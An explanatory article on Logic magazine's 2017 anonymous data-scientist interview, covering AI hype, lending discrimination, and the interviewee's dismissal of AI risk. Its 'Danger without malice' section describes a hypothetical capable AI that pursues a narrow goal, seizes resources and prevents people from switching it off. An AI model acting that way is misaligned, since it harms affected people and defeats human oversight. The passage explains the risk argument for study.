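# Logic magazine's 2017 interview with an anonymous data scientist

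## The interview, how it was made and how it was received

"The Smart, the Stupid, and the Catastrophically Scary" is a long interview with an unnamed data scientist about artificial intelligence (AI), the hype around it and its use in finance. Logic, a small San Francisco magazine about technology, conducted the interview in November 2016 and printed it in its first issue, "Intelligence", in 2017. The interviewee sells machine-learning work to clients and thinks much of the talk about AI is marketing.

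The technology news site The Next Web reprinted two remarks from the interview that bear on debates about AI risk. In *Why most data scientists are frauds, according to a data scientist* (2017), the interviewee mocks the "yahoos and Elon Musk types who think robots are going to kill us". In *The future of FinTech is racist, according to this anonymous data scientist* (2017), the interviewee says that companies that use machine learning to choose borrowers are discriminating by race. Critics of AI risk often combine these views to argue that fear of killer robots draws attention away from harm that software already does. The interviewee doesn't connect them in the excerpts that The Next Web reprinted.

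### The magazine

Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel, Jim Fingal and Christa Hartsock launched and edited Logic, and Xiaowei Wang was its art director. According to Harvard Magazine's March 2017 profile, *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*, three of the four editors had backgrounds in technology, while Weigel was finishing a doctorate in comparative literature and film at Yale. They financed the magazine from their own savings, kept their full-time jobs and printed 500 copies of the first issue. Payments to writers made up more than 60 percent of its costs.

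Logic's editors criticized journalism at least as much as the technology industry. In *Disruption*, the manifesto in the first issue, they called most writing about technology "shallow and pointless". They argued that communications teams feed reporters anecdotes about company founders, that the reporters are too overworked to refuse them, and that news editors want caricatures that people will share. In such stories, robots will "either free us from drudgery or destroy civilization". Logic's editors preferred to ask how the tools work, who pays for them, and whom they enrich or impoverish. They described themselves and their readers as "both insiders and outsiders".

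Politics made the complaint more urgent. In *hello world*, the editors' letter in the same issue, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues recall that they decided to start a magazine the year before, and that Donald Trump's election then made them wonder why anyone should publish on technology at all. One of their answers was that the stakes were now too high for "stupid conversations about important things". The election's influence also shows in the interview, which dates from the same month. At one point the interviewee describes lending algorithms as free of liberal pieties and apologises for sounding "too Trumpian".

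A working data scientist was an obvious guest for Logic. CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, an entry in a literary magazine association's directory, gives Logic's mission as "giving a voice to the rank-and-file tech workers" and explaining what the industry hides from view. AJ+'s *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement* describes Logic's contributors as ranging from warehouse workers to data scientists. The interviewee is an awkward fit for "rank-and-file", though, as a veteran who sells machine learning to clients and mentions a friendship with a well-known venture capitalist.

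The magazine has since changed hands and name. Abdurahman and Wang (2022) set out plans in *Issue 18 / Pivot* to continue Logic as Logic(s), with Khadijah Abdurahman as editor in chief. Incite, a Columbia University institute, became the magazine's partner in 2023, and its page *Logic(s) Magazine* lists the partnership as a completed project that ended in 2025. The magazine's website now labels articles from the 2017 issue "Logic(s) issue 1", so citations of the interview may use either name.

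### A conversation over beer, in four parts

The editors explained how they made the piece in an introduction to the web version, which the blog Climateer Investing quoted in a 2019 post with the same title as the interview, *The Smart, the Stupid, and the Catastrophically Scary*. They talked with the interviewee for hours over beer and Chinese food. The edited transcript was far too long for one article, so they divided it by theme into four installments: "Introduction", "Deep Learning", "FinTech" and "The Future". They spread these through the print issue and put them together on one page online.

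Readers of the print magazine therefore encountered the same interviewee repeatedly between other articles. Logic's *Issue 1*, the shop page for the issue, lists Ava Kofman on brain scanners, Miriam Posner on how men pushed women out of programming, and Conrad Amenta on software that turns doctors into data entry clerks. Several of these pieces deal with harm that technology was already doing, and the interview fit well with them.

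The format also affects how closely to read a single phrase, because the interview was a mealtime conversation that editors then trimmed. The interviewee swears, exaggerates, says "or whatever" in the middle of an explanation, and uses "unilaterally" where the sense seems to call for "uniformly". It is fair to hold the speaker to the main claims, since the editors chose what to print, but not to every adverb. The claims discussed below come from "Introduction" and "FinTech", mostly in The Next Web's abridgement. Nothing below relies on "Deep Learning" or "The Future", whose text was not available.

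### The terms

Early on, Logic's interviewer asks how data science, machine learning and artificial intelligence differ. The interviewee calls "data science" a "really shifty" term, places it close to statistics, describes machine learning as "predictive optimization", and complains that "artificial intelligence" has become too fashionable to be useful. This outline is sound, but a newcomer needs more detail.

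Data science uses methods close to those of statistics to find patterns in large data sets and make predictions from them. A shop does a simple version of this when it studies two years of receipts to decide how much milk to order next week. Machine learning means building programs by fitting their behaviour to data instead of writing out the rules by hand. To make a spam filter this way, a programmer collects messages that people have marked as spam or genuine and picks a formula with adjustable numbers. The computer then changes those numbers step by step until the formula's results match the human labels as closely as it can make them. This search for the best numbers is the "optimization" in the interviewee's phrase.

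Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a formula made of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the result through a simple function to units in the next layer. In a network that recognises photographs, early layers may respond to edges, and later layers to shapes made of edges and then to whole faces, without any programmer having described a face.

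"Artificial intelligence" covers all of this and much more, including things nobody has built. Much of the interviewee's irritation concerns human-level AI, called "strong AI" in the interview, which is a system able to do the range of intellectual work a person can. (Philosophers use "strong AI" for a different idea, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.) Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person can expect AI to reach human-level capability without fearing either outcome.

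FinTech, short for financial technology, refers to companies that sell loans, investments or other financial services mainly through software. Suppose the law forbids such a company to consider an applicant's race but lets it consider the postcode. Where people of different races live in different districts, the postcode still reveals much about the applicant's race. Statisticians call it a proxy variable. Disparate impact is the legal term for when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody at the company intended it.

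### What anonymity gives and what it costs

Logic did not print the interviewee's name, employer or biography, and this anonymity allowed the interviewee to speak frankly about money. The interviewee admits that the phrase "big data machine learning" makes selling easier because customers have heard of it and want it, while an honest account of the mathematics would take longer and persuade fewer of them. Few consultants would say that under their own names where clients could read it. The interviewee also names lenders, including SoFi and Earnest, while making accusations that could concern a company's lawyers.

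Anonymity was a common condition for such interviews at the time. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation from the month after the Logic interview, draws on interviews with machine-learning researchers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, most of whom agreed to talk only if their names and workplaces were withheld. Anonymity is still common ten years later. Everyone interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) was promised it, and could ask for the transcript, adjust their answers or choose to go public.

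But both of those projects gave readers information that Logic did not. The dissertation's author reports that every interviewee had a doctorate, nearly all of them in computer science with a focus on machine learning, and explains that the sample grew as researchers recommended others, which may bias it. These details don't identify anyone. Logic's readers learn only that the editors call the interviewee a "veteran", that the interviewee speaks in passing "as a mathematician", and that some remarks suggest first-hand experience with credit models. The editors don't mention letting the interviewee correct the transcript. Because Logic interviewed only one person, readers also can't tell whether an opinion is common in the trade or a personal grudge.

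The missing biography matters most where the interviewee argues from credentials. In "Introduction", the interviewee argues that people with doctorates in AI do not found companies promising human-level AI, because years of failed models have taught them not to. It is not clear from the excerpt whether the interviewee has such a doctorate.

Anonymity also weakens anecdotes. In "FinTech", the interviewee says "I can tell you exactly what happened" before explaining why one lender gave up a plan to judge borrowers by their social media profiles. The interviewee heard the story from a former employee, and the text names neither this person nor the company. The story may well be true, but nobody outside can check it, so it should count as an illustration of how such a scheme could go wrong, not as evidence that one did.

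Readers can check much of the interview against the public record without knowing who the interviewee is. For example, they can check whether a postcode can stand in for race, whether a court ruled against a lender, and whether machines came to do work that the interviewee thought was far off.

### Reception

The earliest mention of the interview seems to be in Harvard Magazine's March 2017 profile of Logic, which picked out the "four-part conversation with an anonymous data scientist" as a highlight of the first issue. On 7 June the newsletter 5it (2017) recommended the issue as "very smart", without singling out the interview.

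The Next Web then reprinted an abridged "Introduction" on 28 December 2017 and an abridged "FinTech" the next day. The first of these ran under a headline that most data scientists are frauds. The interviewee had said something narrower: that the people "most confident about self-identifying as data scientists are almost unilaterally frauds". The difference is easy to put in numbers. If one data scientist in ten belongs to that very confident group, and every one of them is a fraud, the interviewee is right and the other nine may still be perfectly honest. The headline does have some excuse, since the interviewee goes on to say that "a lot of data science" resembles the companies that promise human-level AI. A lot is still not most. (Logic had also asked whether the interviewee self-identifies as a data scientist. In the reprint, the reply never gets round to a yes or a no.)

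The abridgement also made a smaller change to the tone. *Logic Magazine*, a blog post recommending the interview (Tanglao, 2018), quotes the passage on selling at greater length than The Next Web did. The Next Web left out two sentences in which the interviewee says that having a label for the work is professionally very useful, and that there is nonetheless "a lot of ridiculous hype around the discipline". Its readers saw a salesperson pleased with the hype, and missed that the same person admitted having a stake in it and still criticised it.

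The second headline, that the future of FinTech is racist, is closer to what the interviewee said. The interviewee says people should presume such lenders are racist until they produce "mountains of evidence otherwise", then drops even that condition.

Some bloggers continued to share the interview. Roland Tanglao wrote in November 2018 that it made him want to read every back issue of Logic. Climateer Investing reposted the introduction and the start of the first answer in February 2019. The blogger's only comment was a comparison between the fast opening and the first line of a comic novel by Max Shulman, in which the narrator is shot four times.

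Little other response is recorded. No reply from a writer on AI safety is known, nor any discussion in a book or research paper. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of people who doubt that AI is dangerous, does not include the interview among its 140 references. The interview is also missing from the 139 references in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which Yampolskiy wrote with Vemir Ambartsoumean.

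Those lists do include other popular writing from the same period, so the interview's absence can't be explained only by where it was published. Yampolskiy's 2021 references include "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. They also include Matthew Graves's reply, published the following January by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni denied in MIT Technology Review that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine on 2 November. The pairing of killer robots with biased algorithms also appears in the 2023 survey, but through Will Knight's 2017 article "Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger" rather than through the interview.

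Cegłowski and Etzioni wrote under their own names and made sustained arguments that opponents could rebut. The anonymous interviewee, at least in "Introduction", dismisses killer robots in half a sentence while defining a term. That difference probably explains the lack of response to the interview better than any judgment of its quality.

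## What the interviewee said about data science and deep learning

In "Introduction", the interviewee gives two explanations for the boom in data science. The unkind one is that it employs people "who got PhDs in the wrong thing" and then realized they wanted a job. The kinder one, which the interviewee calls a bit contrarian, is that data science is "really, really good marketing".

### Frauds and the wrong doctorates

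When the interviewee calls data scientists "frauds", the complaint is that the most confident of them have seen only "a little bit of real stuff" and work at the edge of the field, not that they fake results. This is hard to test because data science has no licence and no agreed list of duties. DJ Patil said in Science Friday's *10 Questions for the Nation's First Chief Data Scientist* that "there's no specific thing that you do", and he would count even the product managers and designers on a self-driving car project as data scientists. By that definition, a designer who has never fitted a model could honestly use the title and still be what the interviewee calls a fraud.

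The remark about doctorates is easier to check. In Y Combinator's *Transitioning from Academia to Data Science*, Jake Klamka, who trains academics for these jobs, recalls asking companies why they weren't hiring his brilliant friends from universities. They told him that the friends were one or two months of mentoring short of what they needed, and that nobody had a month or two to spare. So the career path the interviewee describes is real. But if two months can close the gap, the doctorate wasn't in such a wrong thing. A physicist who has spent years picking faint signals out of noisy measurements already knows much of the statistics. (Klamka's business depends on the gap being short, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

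The label "big data machine learning" makes the interviewee's own work easier to sell, which fits the marketing explanation. But the label replaces a long account of the mathematics that might have helped a client tell good work from bad.

### Where the name came from

As far as the interviewee knows, Jeff Hammerbacher invented the term "data science" at Facebook, where he ran a data team before co-founding the software company Cloudera. *The Data Science Handbook*, a book of interviews, says that Patil, then at LinkedIn, "co-coined the term 'Data Scientist' with Jeff Hammerbacher".

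The term "data science" is much older. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur used it in a 1974 textbook, *Concise Survey of Computer Methods*. In 2001, three years before Facebook was founded, the statistician William Cleveland proposed it as the name for an expanded form of statistics.

The interviewee also mentions a venture capitalist friend who became famous for coining "machine intelligence". Researchers in Edinburgh had used that phrase as the title of a book series from 1967. In both cases the technology industry made an old academic phrase fashionable. This is better evidence than the stories of invention for the interviewee's view that the labels are marketing.

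### How well the definitions hold up

The interviewee aptly calls machine learning "predictive optimization". Kellogg (2021) explains in *The Mountain in the Machine* that each small adjustment during training usually goes in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Textbooks compare this to finding a summit in fog by always stepping uphill. Kellogg argues that, in practice, the field has come to equate learning with optimization.

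The word "predictive" matters too, because a program could memorise its training examples, make no errors on them, and still be useless on new ones.

Placing data science close to statistics also matches ordinary usage, though the two differ more in purpose than in mathematics. In an interview with the journalist Lee Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan calls deep learning largely a rebranding of neural networks, an idea that goes back to the 1960s. He says each artificial "neuron" is mathematically the same as logistic regression, a statistical method from the 1950s. A statistician might use that method to learn how much smoking raises the risk of a disease, while an engineer might use it to predict which patients will fall ill.

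The interviewee treats "artificial intelligence" as a separate label, made rather disreputable by decades of over-promising, whereas academics use the term for the whole field.

Others complained about the labels around the same time. In *It used to be called big data*, Rachel Thomas (2016), of the teaching group fast.ai, objected to a venture capitalist's claim at a conference that what used to be called big data, and then machine learning, was now called deep learning. Thomas wrote that these are "most definitely not" the same thing. Big data is the input, and deep learning is one way of using it. In Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that people who now said they did artificial intelligence would have said "I do statistics" two years earlier.

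*Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Katz, 2017) tried to measure the change. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in newspapers and journals rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had become popular. At NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the share of papers that used the phrase roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Katz concludes that large technology companies had rebranded the analysis of big data as AI, partly by hiring the academics who did that analysis.

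The counts show that the label spread, but not why. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat all its rivals in a major image-recognition contest, so a real advance could also explain the sharp rise in 2013. Companies can also relabel a field while improving it.

### Why interactions seem to need so much data

The interviewee says that without the hype and the money to be made, data science would mean that data sets have become large enough to reveal how variables interact. This is the main technical argument in "Introduction".

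An interaction is an effect that variables have together. Take a staircase light with a switch at each end. The position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both settle it. The interviewee has milder cases in mind, where each variable is only a weak signal and the useful information lies in the combinations. (The interviewee also calls these "correlations", which is loose. Two variables are correlated if they tend to move together, and the two switches needn't do that.)

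With N variables there are N(N−1)/2 possible pairs and N(N−1)(N−2)/6 possible triples. The interviewee shortens these to "N-squared" and "N-cubed", which correctly describes how fast the counts grow.

| Variables | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Suppose a model has 1,000 variables and a separate adjustable number for every pair of them. That makes 499,500 unknowns, and without further assumptions, at least that many records are needed to fix them, just as two unknowns in school algebra need two equations. If every triple also had its own number, the model would need about one record for every two people in the United States.

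Chance also produces false findings. If none of the 499,500 pairs had any real effect, a test with the usual 5 percent error rate would still flag about 25,000 of them. Jordan described an extreme version of this problem to Gomes. He considered every possible combination of columns in a database, not only pairs and triples, and 100 columns already give about 10^30 combinations. For any outcome, he said, some combination will predict it perfectly by luck, much as one of billions of typing monkeys will write Shakespeare.

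Jordan and the interviewee start from the same kind of arithmetic but reach different conclusions. The interviewee sees massive data as the solution. Jordan warns that people with more data also try more hypotheses, and that many of their findings will be false if the hypotheses multiply faster than "the statistical strength of the data". The disagreement disappears if we distinguish rows from columns. Adding rows, or customers, helps, but adding columns, or facts about each customer, creates more combinations to search and can make matters worse. Jordan's statement is more careful because the interviewee's "massive amounts of data" could mean either.

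### Where the count overstates the problem

The interviewee says massive data is "the only way" to deal with so many interactions. That claim is too strong, even for an analyst who checks the combinations one at a time.

Suppose one combination has a real but weak correlation of 0.05 with the outcome. To have an even chance of detecting it, an analyst needs about (z/0.05)² records, where z is how far a result must stand out from chance to count. For a single combination chosen in advance, z is 1.96 and the analyst needs about 1,540 records. Searching all 499,500 pairs while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent raises z to about 5.33 and the number of records needed to about 11,400. For all 166 million triples, z is about 6.30 and the analyst needs about 15,900 records.

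The search grew 166-million-fold, but the data needed grew only about tenfold. The weakness of the signal matters far more, since halving the correlation to 0.025 quadruples the data needed in every case. The interviewee is right that weak signals need a lot of data, but the main reason is their weakness rather than the size of the search.

Other methods fit all the combinations at once and assume that most have no effect. The best known is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It penalises a model for the size of its adjustable numbers, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Under favourable conditions, the number of records needed grows roughly with the number of real effects times the logarithm of the number of combinations. Going from 100 variables to 1,000, with all pairs and triples included, multiplies the number of combinations by about 1,000 but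 the number of records needed by only about 1.6. This works only if the assumption is roughly true. If thousands of tiny interactions matter, or if many variables are near copies of one another, the lasso can easily pick the wrong combinations.

Deep learning deals with the number of possible pairs differently, by using structure that many examples share. AlexNet took in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 1.26 billion possible pairs of pixels. It learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, or roughly one for every thousand pairs. This worked because it applied the same small filters across the whole picture, so what it learned about edges in one corner also applied in the others.

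AlexNet also had about 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far more than the number of photographs it was trained on. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that, under the theory of the time, a model was guaranteed to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of its training examples) only if it had more data than parameters. He says researchers now know this theory is "very incomplete", because networks can avoid overfitting with less data.

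Why deep learning works so well was a puzzle for years. Campolo and Crawford (2020) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks that real images and speech have some property that makes them easy for deep networks to learn, and that the reason is "still anyone's guess". That may be changing, since *Learning Mechanics*, from Imbue, an AI company that supports research on the question, says that a rigorous theory is "beginning to emerge".

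The interviewee's point still holds for a network trained from scratch on few examples. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy tested whether a neural network could repeat Johannes Kepler's work on the planets. In Preposterous Universe's *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics of Neural Nets and AI* (2025), he says the answer was "absolutely not". Kepler had only a few tens of positions for Mars and Jupiter, so Ananthaswamy had to write a simulation that produced far more data before his simple networks could learn to predict orbits. Kepler needed so little data partly because he was looking for a simple geometric curve, which ruled out nearly all other possibilities in advance.

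### Robo-advisers

The interviewee's best example of hype is the robo-adviser, a "FinTech" service that chooses investments for a customer automatically online. In 2016 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, described such services as collecting client data and building portfolios of exchange-traded funds at very low cost. Investors buy and sell these funds like shares, and most of them follow a market index. The interviewee says robo-advisers are "applying a formula", and a reasonable one, but are AI "only in the loosest sense of the word".

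A crude version of the program would follow an old rule of thumb and learn nothing from data. The percentage in shares is 110 minus the customer's age, and the rest goes into bonds, so a 30-year-old gets 80 percent shares. If a rising market takes that to 85 percent, the program sells shares until the figure is 80 again.

Real robo-advisers commonly use something closer to Harry Markowitz's 1952 method, which finds the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. This is optimization, and the interviewee grants that a neural network is also, "at some level", optimizing a function. But training a network changes its formula until it fits past examples, while a robo-adviser of this kind uses a fixed formula to work out each customer's mix. The interviewee is therefore right to separate the two, but exaggerates in saying that robo-advisers don't assess markets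 quantitatively. Markowitz's method needs calculated estimates of each investment's return and risk.

People did use the label "AI" loosely. Santa Clara University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence in Fintech* (2017), a blog post from three months after the interview, includes the robo-adviser Wealthfront among its examples of AI in finance. Some companies later went well beyond loose labelling, and in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia could not do this. The two firms paid a total of $400,000.

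### Hype since the interview

Jordan told Gomes in 2014 that a "big-data winter" would follow within two to five years, when disappointed investors stopped paying for data analysis. The interviewee saw signs of "a bubble in AI" in 2016. The winter didn't come. The phrase "big data" went out of fashion, but investment shifted to AI and kept growing.

Companies that sell AI still accuse one another of hype. In Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a Fundraising Shtick*, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir says that AI laboratories predict mass unemployment to attract investors. Palantir also sells AI, so Sankar's position is much like the interviewee's. Both argue that a claim helps to sell something, but that doesn't show the claim is false.

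Jordan's warning about trying too many things and believing the best result has held up better than his forecast. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could leave weaker scores unpublished. If 27 equally good versions are tested, the top score will on average be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. Chatbot Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study.

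## The case against human-level AI and killer robots

The interviewee's remarks about human-level AI and killer robots come at different points in "Introduction", as The Next Web reprinted it, and the interviewee never sets them out as an argument. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. People with doctorates in AI have spent years building bad models and watching robots fall over.
2. They know how limited the technology is, so none of them would start a company promising human-level AI.
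3. The people who do start such companies come from neighbouring fields, such as physics or electrical engineering.
4. AI has been over-promising and under-delivering "since the dawn of computing".
5. So nobody needs to take seriously the "Elon Musk types" who think robots will kill us.

Most of this argument is about whether anyone can build human-level AI soon. The conclusion about killer robots also depends on what such a system would do once built, and a robot falling over is not evidence about that.

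### What falling robots taught

Robots from several countries really did fall over at the June 2015 finals of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs, and a video of them falling spread widely. A year later, no program could hold a sensible conversation for long, let alone do the range of work a person can. The interviewee attributes the view "We are nowhere near that" to people who know bad robots, and it was a fair description of 2016.

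It is less clear that watching AI fail makes researchers doubt its future. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tested a similar idea in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a few months before the interview. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

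Where researchers had been undergraduates predicted their answers far better than seniority or number of citations, neither of which had predictive value. Those who had studied in Asia gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years, though both groups had presumably seen much the same evidence of what robots could do.

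### Who starts the companies

The interviewee's claim that "no person with a PhD in AI starts one of these companies" was already false. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, two years after finishing a doctorate with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, earned a doctorate in machine learning at Toronto and co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Elon Musk and others. OpenAI's launch announcement discussed both the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do.

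The interviewee could answer that neither laboratory claimed to know "the secret", and that OpenAI began as a non-profit. Some companies did fit the description. Dileep George, who co-founded the California start-up Vicarious to build human-like intelligence, had a doctorate in electrical engineering, though his thesis was about how the brain might work. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. There was a pattern, but it had exceptions at the two most important laboratories.

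Legg also counts against the conclusion about killer robots. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk to humanity. He had the right doctorate and had presumably built plenty of bad models, yet he both worked towards human-level AI and feared it.

### Over-promising, and the opposite mistake

The interviewee is right about the history of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) describes a cycle known as an "AI winter", in which disappointment, funding cuts, failed start-ups and ruined careers tend to follow such promises.

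This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, but it doesn't mean the date must be far off, because sceptical forecasts fail too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one version of the test. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, though they underestimated revenue growth.

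The 2016 survey allows a test over a longer period, using the people whose experience the interviewee relies on. Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do 32 particular tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated those questions with a larger group in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Record by December 2026 |
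|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Researchers in late 2023 still placed it in the future |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | Coding assistants did this by 2021 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model outscored them in 2025 |
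| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | 2059 | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new results in 2025, on problems that people chose |

The researchers expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded at the Putnam math competition, but they got the order wrong. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that computers often find things a one-year-old does easily, such as seeing and moving, harder than tasks that adults find difficult. Robots' clumsiness is therefore poor evidence of how well software will soon reason.

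### Progress since 2016

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. AI had also begun to produce new mathematics. In May, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.

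Software agents, AI systems that carry out a job over many steps, now often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI. It found that the length of the tasks the best models could complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long they took people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

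Robots have improved too. At the Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, the winner took two hours and 40 minutes, and some of the other robots fell over. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, more than half a minute faster than the human record. But it is still much easier to prepare a robot to run a course than to tidy a stranger's kitchen.

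The interviewee's wariness about capability is still relevant. Finishing a task half the time is a low standard, and METR found that the tasks models could finish 80% of the time in 2025 were roughly a fifth as long as those they could finish half the time. An assistant that meets the 80% standard still fails one task in five, so somebody has to check its work.

### Danger without malice

In 2016, the leading academic version of the worry that "robots are going to kill us" did not depend on robots, or on the hatred of people that the phrase suggests. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had set it out in 2014 in a reply to Lanier's essay, arguing that with a highly capable system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

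The reasoning is partly mathematical. If a program can control n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values if that improves its score even slightly. People then lose anything they care about that depends on those other variables.

Suppose a program runs a greenhouse with instructions to grow as many tomatoes as possible, using water from a well it shares with a village. The first 10,000 litres a day yield 500 kilograms of tomatoes, the next 10,000 add five kilograms, and the next 10,000 add one. A human gardener would stop early and leave water for the villagers. The program keeps pumping for the last kilogram because its instructions give no weight to the villagers.

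The harm depends on what the program can do. A simple one can only open its own tap, and a villager can switch it off. A far more capable one might buy water rights or hire contractors to dig new wells. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since that would end tomato production. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that this holds for almost any goal, because an AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation and acquires resources.

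Bostrom argued that understanding people's wishes is separate from acting on them. The program could predict the villagers' complaints perfectly and still have no goal except growing tomatoes. He was answering the objection that a machine clever enough to do all this would understand that nobody wanted the village to go thirsty.

The interviewee accepts part of this, saying in "FinTech" that machines are "literally amoral" and optimise what people tell them to. If that is true of a credit model, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be true of a more powerful system. The interviewee would need a further reason to think that powerful systems will have safe goals or that people will be able to stop them, and offers none in "Introduction".

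Lanier did try to answer the argument. He imagined cheap assassination drones controlled first by terrorists or bored teenagers and then by an AI, and held that it makes no difference who controls them. He thought the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, so society should control drones and stop worrying about algorithms. Controlling drones would help in both cases. But a capable planner could use other actuators, such as people it pays or existing machines it breaks into, and a regulator can't list all of those in advance.

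### What researchers thought of the risk

Researchers already took the risk seriously before the interview. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would be developed around 2040 to 2050, and about a one in three chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Some respondents had attended a conference on general AI, so they may have been more inclined than most to believe in it.

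The 2016 survey drew on a broader group. Its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. The median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, and of an extremely good one at 20 percent. Grace and colleagues also showed researchers an excerpt from Russell's argument. Seventy percent thought the problem it raised was at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

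That last answer is the survey's best support for the interviewee. A person can accept that a powerful system with a bad goal would be dangerous and still think the danger was too remote to worry about in 2016. It is harder to justify calling the people who worry "yahoos" when the median specialist gave extinction or something similarly bad a one-in-twenty chance.

By October 2023, researchers expected human-level AI sooner. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds of it by 2047. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. More than half now called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field.

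These numbers are less reliable than they look. In 2023, the researchers gave even odds that machines would take over every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions mean almost the same thing. The paper also cites a separate 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. And 55 percent of the researchers asked in 2023 thought, as the interviewee probably would have, that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

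### Two other sceptics

Cegłowski (2016) was sceptical for different reasons. In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he argued that intelligence does not necessarily bring power. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. He also doubted that a complex mind would pursue one simple goal, and thought the fear of superintelligence had much in common with a religion.

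Unlike the interviewee's objections, those would still apply if somebody built human-level AI tomorrow, but they aren't decisive. Cats and emus frustrate individual plans, but people still decide how much land emus have, largely because people plan and cooperate better.

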